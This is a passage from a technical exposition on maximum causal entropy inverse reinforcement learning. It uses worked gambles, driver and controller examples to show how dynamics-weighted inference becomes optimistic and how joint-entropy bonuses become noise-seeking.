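For the risky action the average is −4 and the bonus is 0.325, so its value is −3.675. The agent takes this action with probability 0.009, compared with 0.007 without the bonus. The effect can be much larger. If the risky action led to one of a thousand equally likely states, all worth −4, the bonus would be log 1,000 = 6.908. The agent would then take the action 87 per cent of the time, only because it couldn't predict which bad state would follow. It would do so even if it knew the odds perfectly.

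The unweighted rule's term log Σ exp V(s') is the largest value of E_q[V(s')] + H(q) over all distributions q on the possible next states, by the same argument as for the soft value. The rule is noise-seeking because H(q) gives the same bonus for random outcomes. It is also optimistic because maximising over q treats the agent as able to choose the probabilities of the next states without penalty.

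Some researchers reward the entropy of states on purpose. The only goal of the agents in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) is to fill the space of possible action-state paths, and a parameter β sets how much the randomness of states counts. At β = 0, only the randomness of actions counts. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reviews a related method, maximum-diffusion reinforcement learning, and argues that the entropy of a robot's state trajectories suits physical exploration better than the entropy of its actions, since a robot that moves its motors randomly may still go nowhere.

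For these purposes, designers want a preference for varied states, but such a preference favours noise as well as useful variety. In the standard example, an agent that seeks unpredictable states can spend all its time in front of a television that shows random pictures. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) acknowledges that its method of exploring by maximising entropy is poorly suited to such "noisy TV" problems. The method currently applies only to deterministic dynamics, where the environment adds no entropy of its own.

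### Different warnings about trajectory entropy

| Rule | What follows r(s,a) in the backup | Value of the risky action | Probability of taking it | Optimistic | Noise-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | log Σ exp V(s') | 5.000 | 0.982 | yes | yes |
| Dynamics-weighted | log E[exp V(s')] | 2.698 | 0.845 | yes | no |
| Joint-entropy bonus | entropy of s' + E[V(s')] | −3.675 | 0.009 | no | yes |

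These results differ so much that a warning against "maximum entropy over trajectories" is of little use unless we know which rule it concerns. Levine's warning is about the dynamics-weighted rule. Gleave and Toyer give two warnings. In their introduction to causal entropy, they point out that ordinary Shannon entropy includes the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. This is a criticism of the joint-entropy bonus. Their later example of the shortcut concerns the dynamics-weighted rule, under which an agent appears to choose its outcomes, subject to a logarithmic penalty.

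Osa and colleagues bring the two problems even closer together. After writing down the dynamics-weighted distribution, they observe that the agent now seems to maximise R(τ) + Σ log P(s'|s,a), with a bias due to the randomness of the environment. In the next subsection, they explain that causal entropy removes the "bonus entropy" of the dynamics and so prevents policies from seeking out highly random states. But the bias in their formula doesn't make policies seek out such states. A log-probability is never positive, so the extra term penalises each uncertain transition. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes of equal worth, each of the ten trajectories loses log 10, and their combined weight is the same as that of one certain outcome. The dynamics-weighted agent errs by overestimating its chances, not by favouring randomness as such.

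Noise-seeking and optimism need different tests. A tester can detect noise-seeking by offering the agent a choice between a certain outcome and a random one in which every result is equally good. A dynamics-weighted agent passes this test, but an agent with a joint-entropy bonus fails it. To detect optimism, the tester can offer a safe option and a gamble with a small chance of a large reward but a poor average. The dynamics-weighted agent fails this test, while the agent with the bonus almost always chooses the safe option.

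### What the policy knows when it acts

The policy we computed from the dynamics-weighted distribution is a table of probabilities with one row for each state (and time step), and the agent needs only its current state to look up a row. In the gamble, the row for the starting state contains 0.845 and 0.155, and the agent draws from it before the outcome is known. Its optimism therefore doesn't come from seeing the future. Osa and colleagues come close to that explanation when they write that standard maximum-entropy IRL implicitly uses the conditional entropy H(A|S), which would make each action depend on future states. Actions do depend on future states under the distribution P(A|S), but not under the policy we computed.

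Future states enter earlier, when the action values are computed. Ziebart and colleagues described this step in 2010 and called it a "latent CRF". It starts from a conditional random field, a model that labels a complete recording, and sums over all the states and actions that haven't happened yet. The resulting policy depends on an average over futures that gives too much weight to the good ones, rather than on any particular future state.

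The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 separates the two stages. Its backward pass runs from the end of the episode to the start and uses the dynamics-weighted backup to compute the action probabilities. Its forward pass then uses the true dynamics to calculate how often an agent with those probabilities would visit each state. In the gamble, the backward pass would give the risky action a probability of 0.845, and the forward pass would give a win in 8.5 per cent of episodes. Under the dynamics-weighted distribution, the probability of winning is 84.5 per cent, so when the dynamics are random, the forward pass doesn't reproduce the distribution from which the policy came.

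The driver example also shows the difference between foresight and optimism. If the valley road costs nothing on a dry day and 50 on a flood day, and the hill road always costs 2, then the valley costs 5 on average and the hill is the better choice. As before, a driver with foresight never takes the valley road when it floods. A driver who follows the dynamics-weighted policy values the valley at log 0.9 = −0.105 and takes it on 87 per cent of days, regardless of the coming weather, and the road floods on one in ten of those days.

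## Maximising causally conditioned entropy

A driver who follows the dynamics-weighted policy takes the valley road too often because the rule behind it lets the odds of a flood vary along with the driver's choices. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues posed a problem in which only the choices can vary. The task is to find the action probabilities P(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁) that

maximise H(A||S)

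such that E[F(S,A)] equals the average of F(S,A) in the record,

given P(S||A)

where F(S,A) lists the features of a trajectory, and the action probabilities sum to one after every history.

The dynamics P(S||A) are given in this problem, like the averages in the record. We use them to compute the expectations, but the solution cannot change them. When we applied Jaynes's derivation to trajectories, we solved for the probability of each whole trajectory, including its outcomes, so the solution could make good outcomes more likely.

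The method requires a policy that can produce the averages in the record, but if the agent was lucky, there may be no such policy. For example, an agent that gambled once and won has an average reward of 5, but no policy can earn more than 1 on average. Ziebart and colleagues point out that we can avoid this problem by also using the known dynamics to compute the record's averages. The gamble then counts as −4, whether the agent won or lost.

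As before, the multipliers on the features act as reward weights and give each step a reward r(s,a). For now, suppose that we know them. What remains is to maximise

E[Σₜ r(Sₜ,Aₜ)] + H(A||S) = E[Σₜ (r(Sₜ,Aₜ) − log π(Aₜ|Sₜ))]

which is the objective of reward plus policy entropy at temperature 1.

### Working backwards from the last step

At the last step T, an agent in state s only has to choose one more action. However likely or unlikely it was to arrive there, the best it can do is to maximise

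Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

This is the single-state problem we solved when introducing the soft value, with r(s,a) as the value of each action. The maximum is V(s) = log Σ exp r(s,a), and the policy that attains it is π(a|s) = exp(r(s,a) − V(s)). The answer is the same for every history that ends in s, so the optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time step, even though the problem allowed it to use the whole history.

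One step earlier, the agent collects r(s,a), moves to some state s', and from there obtains V(s') in reward and entropy combined. It should therefore maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

where the inner sum runs over the next states s'. The choice at this step has no effect on the numbers P(s'|s,a) or V(s'), so the new term simply adds to the reward. The problem has the same form as before, and so does its solution. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives the general rule:

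Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The optimism disappears in the term for the next state. The dynamics-weighted rule, as we saw, behaves as if the agent could replace the true probabilities P with others, q, for a fee equal to the divergence between them. The term would then be

max over q of Σ q(s') [V(s') − log (q(s')/P(s'|s,a))] = log E[exp V(s')]

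**Taking the dynamics as given means setting q = P.** The logarithm of the ratio becomes log 1 = 0, there is nothing left to maximise, and the term is

Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') = E[V(s')]

The two recursions are otherwise identical.

Gleave and Toyer reach the same result by calculus. They differentiate the objective, with its constraints, with respect to each π(a|s) at each time step. Apart from the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one, every term in the derivative contains the probability of being in state s at that time. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by this probability gives

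log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + (expected later reward and entropy) − (a constant for each state)

How often the agent visits a state therefore doesn't affect what it should do there. If it never visits the state, the division fails, and the objective doesn't depend on the policy there. Gleave and Toyer use the recursion to avoid computing the expectation directly, which would mean listing exponentially many trajectories.

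### The algorithm

The recursion translates directly into the inference procedure of Ziebart and colleagues:

1. For the last time step, set Q(s,a) = r(s,a) for every state and action.
2. In every state, compute V(s) as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of Q(s,a).
3. Store the action probabilities exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) for this time step.
4. Go back one time step. For every state and action, average V over the possible next states using the true probabilities, add r(s,a), and store the result as Q(s,a). Then return to step 2, and stop once the first time step has its probabilities.

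With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 time steps, this takes about two million multiplications, while there are about 10³⁰ possible action sequences. Replacing the log-sum-exp in step 2 with a maximum gives value iteration, Richard Bellman's standard method for finding an optimal policy.

The driver's choice of road shows how the averaging works over two steps. The hill road costs 2. The valley road costs nothing on a dry day, but it floods one day in ten. Suppose a driver who meets the flood can turn back at a cost of 49 or wait at a cost of 50. Working backwards from the flood, the driver turns back with probability 0.731, and the soft value of the flooded state is −49 + 0.313 = −48.687. The soft value of the dry road is 0, since it has no cost and leaves no choice to make. The valley road is therefore worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−48.687) = −4.869, compared with −2 for the hill road, and the driver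 takes the valley road on 5.4 per cent of days. Under the dynamics-weighted rule, the option of turning back would change almost nothing, and the driver would still take the valley road on 87 per cent of days.

### Solving the gamble

In the gamble, the safe action has Q = 1, and the risky action has Q = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4. The probability of the risky action is

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁵) = 0.0067

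and the true expected return is 0.9933 × 1 + 0.0067 × (−4) = 0.97.

| Rule | Value of the risky action | Probability of taking it | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 5.000 | 0.982 | −3.91 |
| Dynamics-weighted | 2.698 | 0.845 | −3.23 |
| Joint-entropy bonus | −3.675 | 0.0092 | 0.95 |
| Causal entropy | −4.000 | 0.0067 | 0.97 |

Always playing safe would earn 1, so the causal agent gives up 0.033 in reward to gain 0.040 nats of entropy. At a lower temperature it would give up less reward. The joint-entropy agent does almost as well here, but only because this gamble has two outcomes. In the version with a thousand outcomes, the joint-entropy agent usually gambles, while the causal agent would still gamble with probability 0.0067.

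Unlike the dynamics-weighted agent, the causal agent also responds to the size of the loss. It would almost never take the risky action if the loss were 1,000 instead of 5.

We can also compare the two rules by the probability that each gives to a whole trajectory. Multiply the causal policy's probabilities exp(Q − V) along the trajectory and substitute the formula for Q. Most of the soft values cancel, and if the starting state s₁ is fixed, the result is

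P(τ) = P(s₂|s₁,a₁) P(s₃|s₂,a₂) … × exp(R(τ) − V(s₁) − L(τ))

where L(τ) is the total luck along the trajectory, the sum over all steps of V(s') − E[V(s')]. The luck at each step is the amount by which the state that followed was better than the average state that could have followed. Without L(τ), this would be the dynamics-weighted form, in which a good outcome raises the probability of the whole trajectory. The causal distribution subtracts the luck again.

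When the agent gambles and wins, for example, the reward is 5, the luck is 5 − (−4) = 9, and V(s₁) is 1.007, so the trajectory's probability is 0.1 × exp(5 − 1.007 − 9) = 0.00067. A loss has a reward of −5 and a luck of −1, which gives 0.9 × exp(−5 − 1.007 + 1) = 0.0060. Losses are nine times as likely as wins, matching the true odds, so the model's forecast matches what happens when an agent follows the policy.

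When the dynamics are deterministic, the formula reduces to exp(R(τ))/Z, with Z = exp V(s₁). Gleave and Toyer prove this as a lemma, and the result explains why the older method works in this case.

### Predicting actions in the worst case

Maximising entropy needs a justification beyond avoiding impossible behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues justify it as a safeguard for someone who has to predict the agent. They extend a result by the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid to settings where information arrives over time.

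The maximum causal entropy policy provably has the smallest worst-case expected loss of any forecast in a game between a forecaster and an adversary. The forecaster announces a probability for every action, given only the states and actions that come before it. The adversary then picks the agent's true policy, which can be any policy whose average features under the known dynamics match those in the record. At each step, the forecaster loses −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the action the agent took, so the total loss is −log P(A||S). With logarithms to base 2, the expected total loss is the average number of bits needed to describe the actions with a code built from the forecast (Chen and Ziebart, 2013, *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*).

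The luck formula gives a short proof that the causal solution minimises the forecaster's worst-case expected loss. If the forecaster announces the causal solution, its loss on a trajectory is V(s₁) − R(τ) + L(τ). The adversary can't change the average of R(τ), because the reward is a weighted sum of features whose averages are fixed. It can't change the average of L(τ) either, which is zero under the true dynamics for any policy. The expected loss therefore equals the causal entropy of the solution, whichever allowed policy the adversary chooses. If the forecaster announces anything else, the adversary can make the causal solution the true policy. The expected loss is then the same causal entropy plus a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the worst case is no smaller.

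Chen and Ziebart prove a counterpart of the theorem for a known policy and unknown dynamics. They let the adversary move first, which duality allows under mild conditions. The best forecast of a known process is the process itself, and its expected loss is the causal entropy, so the adversary picks the process with the highest causal entropy.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to rules that maximise joint or conditional entropy and then average out the later states. To see why, suppose the driver can also take a ridge road that always costs 5. The hill road still costs 2, and the valley road costs 50 if it floods and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is also 5. The record gives only the driver's average cost, which is 3.5. The driver must then take the hill road on half of all days, but could split the other days in any way between the valley and the ridge.

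The next table gives three forecasts and their expected losses against the two most extreme drivers that fit the record. One driver never takes the ridge road and the other never takes the valley road.

| Forecast | Hill | Valley | Ridge | Loss if never ridge | Loss if never valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Joint entropy | 0.500 | 0.290 | 0.210 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
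| Dynamics-weighted | 0.341 | 0.488 | 0.171 | 0.90 | 1.42 |

Maximising joint entropy is the right strategy in a game where the forecaster must predict the weather as well as the road. An adversary then gains by sending the driver down the valley, where the outcome is hard to predict, so the forecast gives the valley a higher probability. But a forecaster who has to predict only the road has no reason to raise this probability, and doing so increases the loss if the driver avoids the valley.

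Conditional entropy corresponds to a game in which the forecaster sees the day's full record of states before predicting the road. The record reveals the road, so all policies tie with a conditional entropy of zero, as they did for the robot on the grid. One of these policies never takes the ridge road, and using it as a forecast would give an infinite loss against a driver who does.

The dynamics-weighted forecast in the table comes from the latent CRF, which averages out the later states. It uses only past information, but it has log E[exp V] where the luck formula has E[V], so the luck no longer averages to zero and the loss depends on how often the driver takes the valley road. The row uses the same reward weights as the causal solution, 0.231 per unit of cost. The best weight for this model would lower its worst-case loss to about 1.10, with a forecast close to one-third for each road,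 which is still worse than 1.04.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the worst case. If the real driver never takes the ridge road, the dynamics-weighted forecast has the smallest loss of the three. Anyone with reason to expect such a driver should use that knowledge. The guarantee also requires the correct dynamics and a true policy that matches the features exactly.

### Is the problem convex?

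Convexity here depends on the choice of variables. Ziebart and colleagues correctly rely on it to derive their solution. Gleave and Toyer, who present what looks like the same problem in different variables, are also correct that it is "not convex in general".

In a convex problem, any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and its objective value is at least as good as the same mixture of their objective values. A search therefore can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. However, whether mixtures are permitted depends on which quantities we mix.

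Consider an agent that walks past a shop every day. It enters with probability p, and once inside it buys something with probability q. The record shows a purchase on a quarter of all days. Gleave and Toyer's variables are the probabilities at each step, here p and q, and in these variables the constraint is

p × q = 0.25

An agent with p = 1 and q = 0.25 satisfies the constraint, as does one with p = 0.25 and q = 1. Halfway between them, p and q are both 0.625 and the agent buys on 39 per cent of days, which violates the constraint. The problem therefore isn't convex.

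Ziebart and colleagues use the probabilities of whole action sequences, P(A||S). In the shop example, these are the probabilities of entering and buying, entering and leaving empty-handed, and walking past. The constraint is now linear, because it only requires the first probability to be 0.25. The two agents become (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.25, 0, 0.75). The point halfway between them, (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), satisfies the constraint and is also the solution with the highest entropy. It corresponds to p = 0.625 and q = 0.4, which is not on the straight line between the agents' original (p, q) pairs.

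The same holds in general. The objective is a sum of terms of the form −P(S||A) P(A||S) log P(A||S). Because the dynamics are given, P(S||A) is a non-negative constant in each term, and −x log x is concave, so the sum is concave. If the dynamics were also unknown, the objective and the constraints would contain products of two unknowns, and this argument would fail.

The sequence probabilities also need a constraint that rules out foresight. If we sum P(A||S) over all later actions, the total must not depend on later states. This constraint is also linear, and it excludes the driver who avoids the valley only on flood days.

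Gleave and Toyer still use Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for convex problems, and obtain the right recursion. Every policy gives a set of sequence probabilities with the same features and causal entropy, so changing the variables doesn't change the best achievable value. Ziebart and colleagues justify the multipliers in the sequence variables by a standard condition for convex problems. This requires that some policy can match the features and that the solution gives every action a positive probability. They add that small modifications, such as allowing the features to differ slightly from the record, extend the result to other cases.

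The sequence probabilities are useful in proofs, but there are too many of them for practical computation. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 time steps, there are about 10³² sequence probabilities, compared with 800 step-by-step probabilities. Chen and Ziebart note this problem in their own version and solve for the multipliers instead.

Another choice of variables, the policy's occupancy measure, makes the problem both convex and small. It records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there. Expected features are linear in these frequencies, and so are the constraints that flow into each state equals flow out. Dividing the frequency of a state and action by the frequency of the state recovers the policy. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, use the occupancy measure to make their problem convex for discounted rewards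 over an infinite horizon. They trace the original non-convexity to the feature-matching constraint, as in the shop example. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* does the same for long-run average rewards.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this "hidden convexity", where a problem looks non-convex but becomes convex after an invertible change of variables. It also notes that entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure. When the objective is strictly concave and at least one solution is feasible, the best occupancy measure is unique, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows for a broad class of such problems. The policy is then unique too, except in states the agent never visits.

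## How large the optimism is and when it vanishes

At temperature α, the dynamics-weighted backup uses α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] in place of the causal backup's E[V(s')]. The difference measures the optimism in units of reward. For the risky action at temperature 1, the difference is 2.698 − (−4) = 6.698, which is large for a gamble whose best and worst outcomes differ by 10.

### How the gap depends on temperature

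The gap can't be negative. The exponential is a convex function, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So E[exp(V/α)] ≥ exp(E[V]/α), and taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

α log E[exp(V/α)] ≥ E[V]

The two sides are equal only if every possible next state has the same value.

Setting q = P in the identity that gave the penalty for good luck shows that the gap is exactly α D(P‖q*), where q* is the altered dynamics. The optimism is therefore large when the altered dynamics are a poor forecast of what really happens, as in the gamble at temperature 1, where they make a win almost certain.

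At high temperatures V/α is small, and we can replace the exponential with the first terms of its series, 1 + V/α + V²/(2α²). Averaging, taking the logarithm and multiplying by α then gives

α log E[exp(V/α)] ≈ E[V] + Var(V)/(2α)

Ito and Kashima (2024) use the same expansion in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* to show that such a formula trades the average against the variance. The gamble's outcomes have a variance of 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9. At temperature 100, the approximate gap is 0.045 and the true gap is 0.046. At temperature 10, the approximation is worse, 0.45 against a true gap of 0.59, because it ignores how lopsided the gamble is.

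Let p be the probability of the best outcome and V* its value. The average E[exp(V/α)] is between p exp(V*/α) and exp(V*/α), so the dynamics-weighted value is between V* + α log p and V*. As the temperature α falls to zero, α log p vanishes however small p is, so the dynamics-weighted value tends to V*. The causal value remains an average over outcomes at every temperature. In the same limit, the soft value tends to the largest action value, so the causal rule becomes ordinary value iteration, while the dynamics-weighted rule chooses the best action as if the best outcome were certain.

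| Temperature α | Dynamics-weighted value of the risky action | Gap from the mean of −4 | Probability of gambling, dynamics-weighted | Probability of gambling, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.95 | 0.05 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 10 | −3.41 | 0.59 | 0.391 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 6.70 | 0.845 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | 4.77 | 8.77 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Lowering the temperature normally brings a policy closer to the one that earns the most reward, as it does for the causal agent. But below a temperature of about 1.76 the dynamics-weighted agent prefers the gamble, and at 0.1 it gambles almost every time. It would still do so if the chance of winning were one in a million, because it would value the risky action at 3.62. Raising the temperature closes the gap between the agents, but at temperature 10 they agree mainly because both choose almost at random, and even the causal agent loses an average of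 0.89 per episode.

### Exponential utility

Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function, and the agent compares gambles by their expected utility. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure reward the agent values equally. If the utility of a total reward W is exp(W/α), the certainty equivalent is α log E[exp(W/α)], the formula in the dynamics-weighted backup. This utility function curves upwards, so a big win counts for more than an equally big loss, and the agent is risk-seeking. At temperature α = 1, it would turn down a sure reward of 2.6 for a gamble that loses 4 on average.

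Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied exponential utility to Markov decision processes in 1972. Exponential utility suits these processes because a sure reward of r raises the certainty equivalent of whatever follows by exactly r, so we can compute values backwards one step at a time. For the same reason, the optimism accumulates. An agent that must play the gamble ten times in a row values the series at 27.0, although the expected total is −40.

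A risk-averse agent reverses the signs and uses −α log E[exp(−W/α)], which for the gamble at temperature 1 is −4.89, below the mean. Watson and Peters (2021) point out in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* that control as inference can only be risk-seeking, with risk-neutral control as a limit, because treating rewards as log-probabilities fixes the sign.

However, the dynamics-weighted agent gambles 84.5 per cent of the time, whereas a conventional risk-seeking controller would always gamble because it takes the action with the highest certainty equivalent. Ito and Kashima observe that the recursion for the control-as-inference posterior resembles the one for risk-seeking control, but applies a log-sum-exp to the actions instead of taking the best one. Their observation left open which objective the posterior policy optimises when the dynamics are random.

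Their answer is a family of objectives with a risk parameter η. Written in terms of reward at temperature 1, the agent maximises

−(1/η) log E[exp(−η Σₜ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)))]

The term −log π is the surprise of each action, and its expected sum is the causal entropy. Instead of averaging reward plus surprise, the agent applies an exponential utility to their total. The best policy is always exponential in the action values, with

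Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/η) log E[exp(−η V(s'))]

This backup becomes the causal one as η tends to 0 and the dynamics-weighted one as η falls to −1. Positive values of η make the agent risk-averse. In the gamble, the probability of the risky action is close to 0.845 when η is near −1, 0.381 at η = −0.5, 0.0067 at η = 0 and 0.0027 at η = 1.

The dynamics-weighted policy is only a limit of this family. At η = −1, the exponential of the surprise is 1/π, which cancels the policy's probabilities in the expectation. In the gamble, every policy that gives both actions nonzero probability then scores log(e + 14.85) = 2.866, so they all tie. For η slightly larger than −1, the best policy is unique.

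### Separating action entropy from exponentiated outcomes

Unlike ordinary value iteration, the dynamics-weighted rule rewards random actions and evaluates outcomes through their exponentials. A single temperature controls both effects, so it is hard to tell which one caused a bad decision.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, separate the two. They noticed that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Each one searches for a distribution q over trajectories, and all of them score q by the same average, that of the trajectory's total reward plus the log-probabilities of its transitions. They differ in the entropy terms that they add to this score:

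| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy it keeps at each step | Result for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The total weight of all trajectories | Actions and next states | 2.866 |
| Planning | The policy with the highest expected exponential utility | Next states | 2.698 |
| Marginal MAP | The best sequence of actions fixed in advance | Next states, minus the mutual information between state and action | 2.698 |
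| MAP | The trajectory with the largest weight | None | 2.697 |

The last column gives the logarithm of each quantity at temperature 1. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable explanation. In a single decision the agent has nothing to react to, so planning and marginal MAP agree. MAP uses only the trajectory in which the agent gambles and wins, which is worth 5 + log 0.1. All four results are well above 1, the highest expected reward any policy can earn.

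Marginal inference is the dynamics-weighted rule. Planning inference drops the entropy of the actions, so its policy is deterministic, but it is just as optimistic. The entropy of the next states and their log-probabilities combine into −D(q‖P), the penalty for altering the dynamics, so this agent can also plan on good luck by accepting that penalty. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) makes the comparison more direct by writing each type of inference as a correction to marginal inference. For planning, the correction removes the entropy of each action given the state. The paper also adds a row for active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents also act to reduce their own uncertainty. Its correction needs further terms for the entropy of observations.

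To control the optimism separately, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduce a second number, λ, and maximise

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ (R(τ) − α Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)))]

Here α still sets the weight of action entropy, and λ sets how strongly the agent exponentiates outcomes. The dynamics-weighted rule sets λ to 1/α, while the causal rule keeps α and lets λ tend to zero. In that limit, the penalty for altering the dynamics, a divergence divided by λ, becomes infinite, so the agent has to plan with the true transition probabilities. With α = 1, the objective with both parameters is the same as Ito and Kashima's, with λ in place of −η.

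Varying α and λ independently in the gamble gives four agents:

| | Outcomes averaged (λ → 0) | Outcomes exponentiated (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No action entropy (α → 0) | Never gambles, earns 1 | Always gambles, earns −4 |
| Action entropy (α = 1) | Gambles with probability 0.0067, earns 0.97 | Gambles with probability 0.845, earns −3.23 |

The agent loses 0.03 from the top to the bottom of the left column, where only action entropy is added. It loses 5 from left to right in the top row and 4.2 in the bottom row, so nearly all of the loss comes from exponentiating the outcomes. Action entropy helps the optimistic agent a little, because acting randomly sometimes leads it to choose the safe action.

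### Experiments on random decision processes

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the types of inference on 5,000 small random decision processes. Each has four time steps, two actions and several binary state variables, and the next value of each variable depends on the action and on two of the variables. The agent receives a reward of 1 if a particular variable is 0 at the end, and no reward otherwise. They set the randomness of each process on a scale from 0, where the dynamics are deterministic, to 1, where the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. They then compared how accurately each method estimated the best achievable utility and how good its next action was.

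In the most random processes, an approximate form of planning inference called value belief propagation did better than all the other types of inference, even though several of those were exact. In nearly deterministic processes, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than value belief propagation. Marginal inference gave poor estimates of the utility at low randomness, but they still led to good actions because they were off by a constant.

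These comparisons don't measure optimism, though. If the reward is 1 or 0 and a policy succeeds with probability p, its expected exponential utility is 1 + (e^λ − 1)p. This rises with p for every positive λ, so exponentiating the reward can't change which policy is best. The differences must have other causes. Marginal inference also includes trajectories in which the agent acts badly later on, MAP uses only one trajectory, and marginal MAP fixes the actions before any outcomes are observed.

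A further test targeted that last weakness. An agent must be at a goal location after seven time steps. When a knob is at its highest setting, the agent can jump to the goal with certainty, but the action that takes it there depends on where it is. Turning the knob down makes every action more likely to lead to the goal, but lowers the final reward from 1 to 0.33. Value belief propagation left the knob at its highest setting and earned 1. A marginal-MAP planner used its first five actions to turn the knob down and earned 0.33, although it could replan at every step. A perfect MAP agent would earn about 0.13 on average.

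The researchers also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each and 30 simulations of 40 steps per problem. In the four domains with randomness below 0.05, value belief propagation performed about as well as the best existing methods. In the other two, where randomness averaged 0.18 and 0.23, it clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC, a strong planner based on marginal MAP. Both methods ran with λ at or near zero, so the advantage again came from planning to react. The experiments support planning inference over its rivals, but the argument against exponentiated outcomes still depends on calculations such as the gamble.

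### A controller that relies on noise

In the gamble, optimism makes an agent bolder. In many control problems it makes an agent do less. Suppose that x is an object's distance from a target at 0, and that the agent pushes it once by an amount u. The object then moves to

x' = x + u + noise

where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The push costs u²/2 and the final distance costs x'²/2. The temperature is 1.

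The causal agent averages the final cost over the noise, which gives ((x + u)² + 1)/2. The constant makes no difference to the choice, so the policy is proportional to

exp(−u²/2 − (x + u)²/2)

This is a normal distribution with mean −x/2 and variance 1/2. On average, the agent pushes the object halfway to the target, exactly as it would without noise.

The dynamics-weighted agent uses log E[exp(−x'²/2)] instead. The integral over the noise gives −(x + u)²/4 − (log 2)/2, so the penalty for missing the target is only half as steep. The policy is now proportional to

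exp(−u²/2 − (x + u)²/4)

which has mean −x/3 and variance 2/3.

The agent pushes less because, under the altered dynamics, it expects the noise to help. Multiplying the noise distribution by exp(−x'²/2) and rescaling gives noise with an average of −(x + u)/2, which carries the object half of the remaining way to the target. If the object starts at 6, the agent pushes it to 4 on average and expects the noise to carry it on to 2. The real noise averages zero, so the object stays at 4 on average. The expected total cost is 11.17, compared with 10 for the causal agent.

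More noise or a lower temperature weakens the dynamics-weighted agent's push further. With noise variance σ² and temperature α, its average push is −x/(2 + σ²/α), while the causal agent's is always −x/2. At temperature 0.1 and variance 1, its average push covers only a twelfth of the distance to the target. As the temperature tends to zero, so does its push, because the best possible outcome is that the noise moves the object exactly to the target without any push.

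Ito and Kashima prove that in problems of this kind, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the average action is the same as that of a conventional risk-sensitive controller. So although the two differed in the gamble, here they differ only in the randomness of the policy. The formula also covers the risk-averse case. At η = 0.5, the agent pushes two-thirds of the way, to guard against noise in the wrong direction. At η = 1, the expected exponential of the cost is infinite and the method fails.

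Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, describe the same weakening in a practical algorithm that infers the control inputs from the costs. Its feedback gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds to the state, shrinks as uncertainty about the state grows. They compare this to the "turn-off phenomenon" in control theory, where controllers act less under uncertainty, and interpret risk-seeking as another instance of it.

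Watson and colleagues also see some use for optimism while the algorithm is still searching for a plan, because it pulls the search towards good trajectories and so speeds up convergence. The algorithm re-estimates the temperature in each round in proportion to the current average cost, so the temperature falls and the optimism rises as the plan improves. But they warn that if the temperature falls too far, the planned trajectories may violate the dynamics.

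It is less clear how much the weaker control worsens performance in practice. Watson and Peters ran the same algorithm on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with and without accounting for the noise in planning. Their best controller follows the feedback rule near the planned path and uses fixed inputs elsewhere. On the cart, its costs were lower when planning ignored the noise (the middle 80 per cent lay between 81,800 and 83,900) than when planning accounted for it (85,100 to 87,400). Weakened feedback may be one reason, but Watson and Peters also blame errors in approximating the noise. With an ordinary feedback controller, ignoring the noise instead raised the costs on the cart from about 95,000 to about 123,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimism.

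### When the two rules agree

If the dynamics are deterministic, only one state can follow each action, so both backups use that state's value. Text generation by a language model is an example, since adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. Ito and Kashima prove a stronger result for this case, that the same policy is optimal for every value of η. The agent's attitude to risk therefore doesn't change the optimal policy, even though the policy itself is random.

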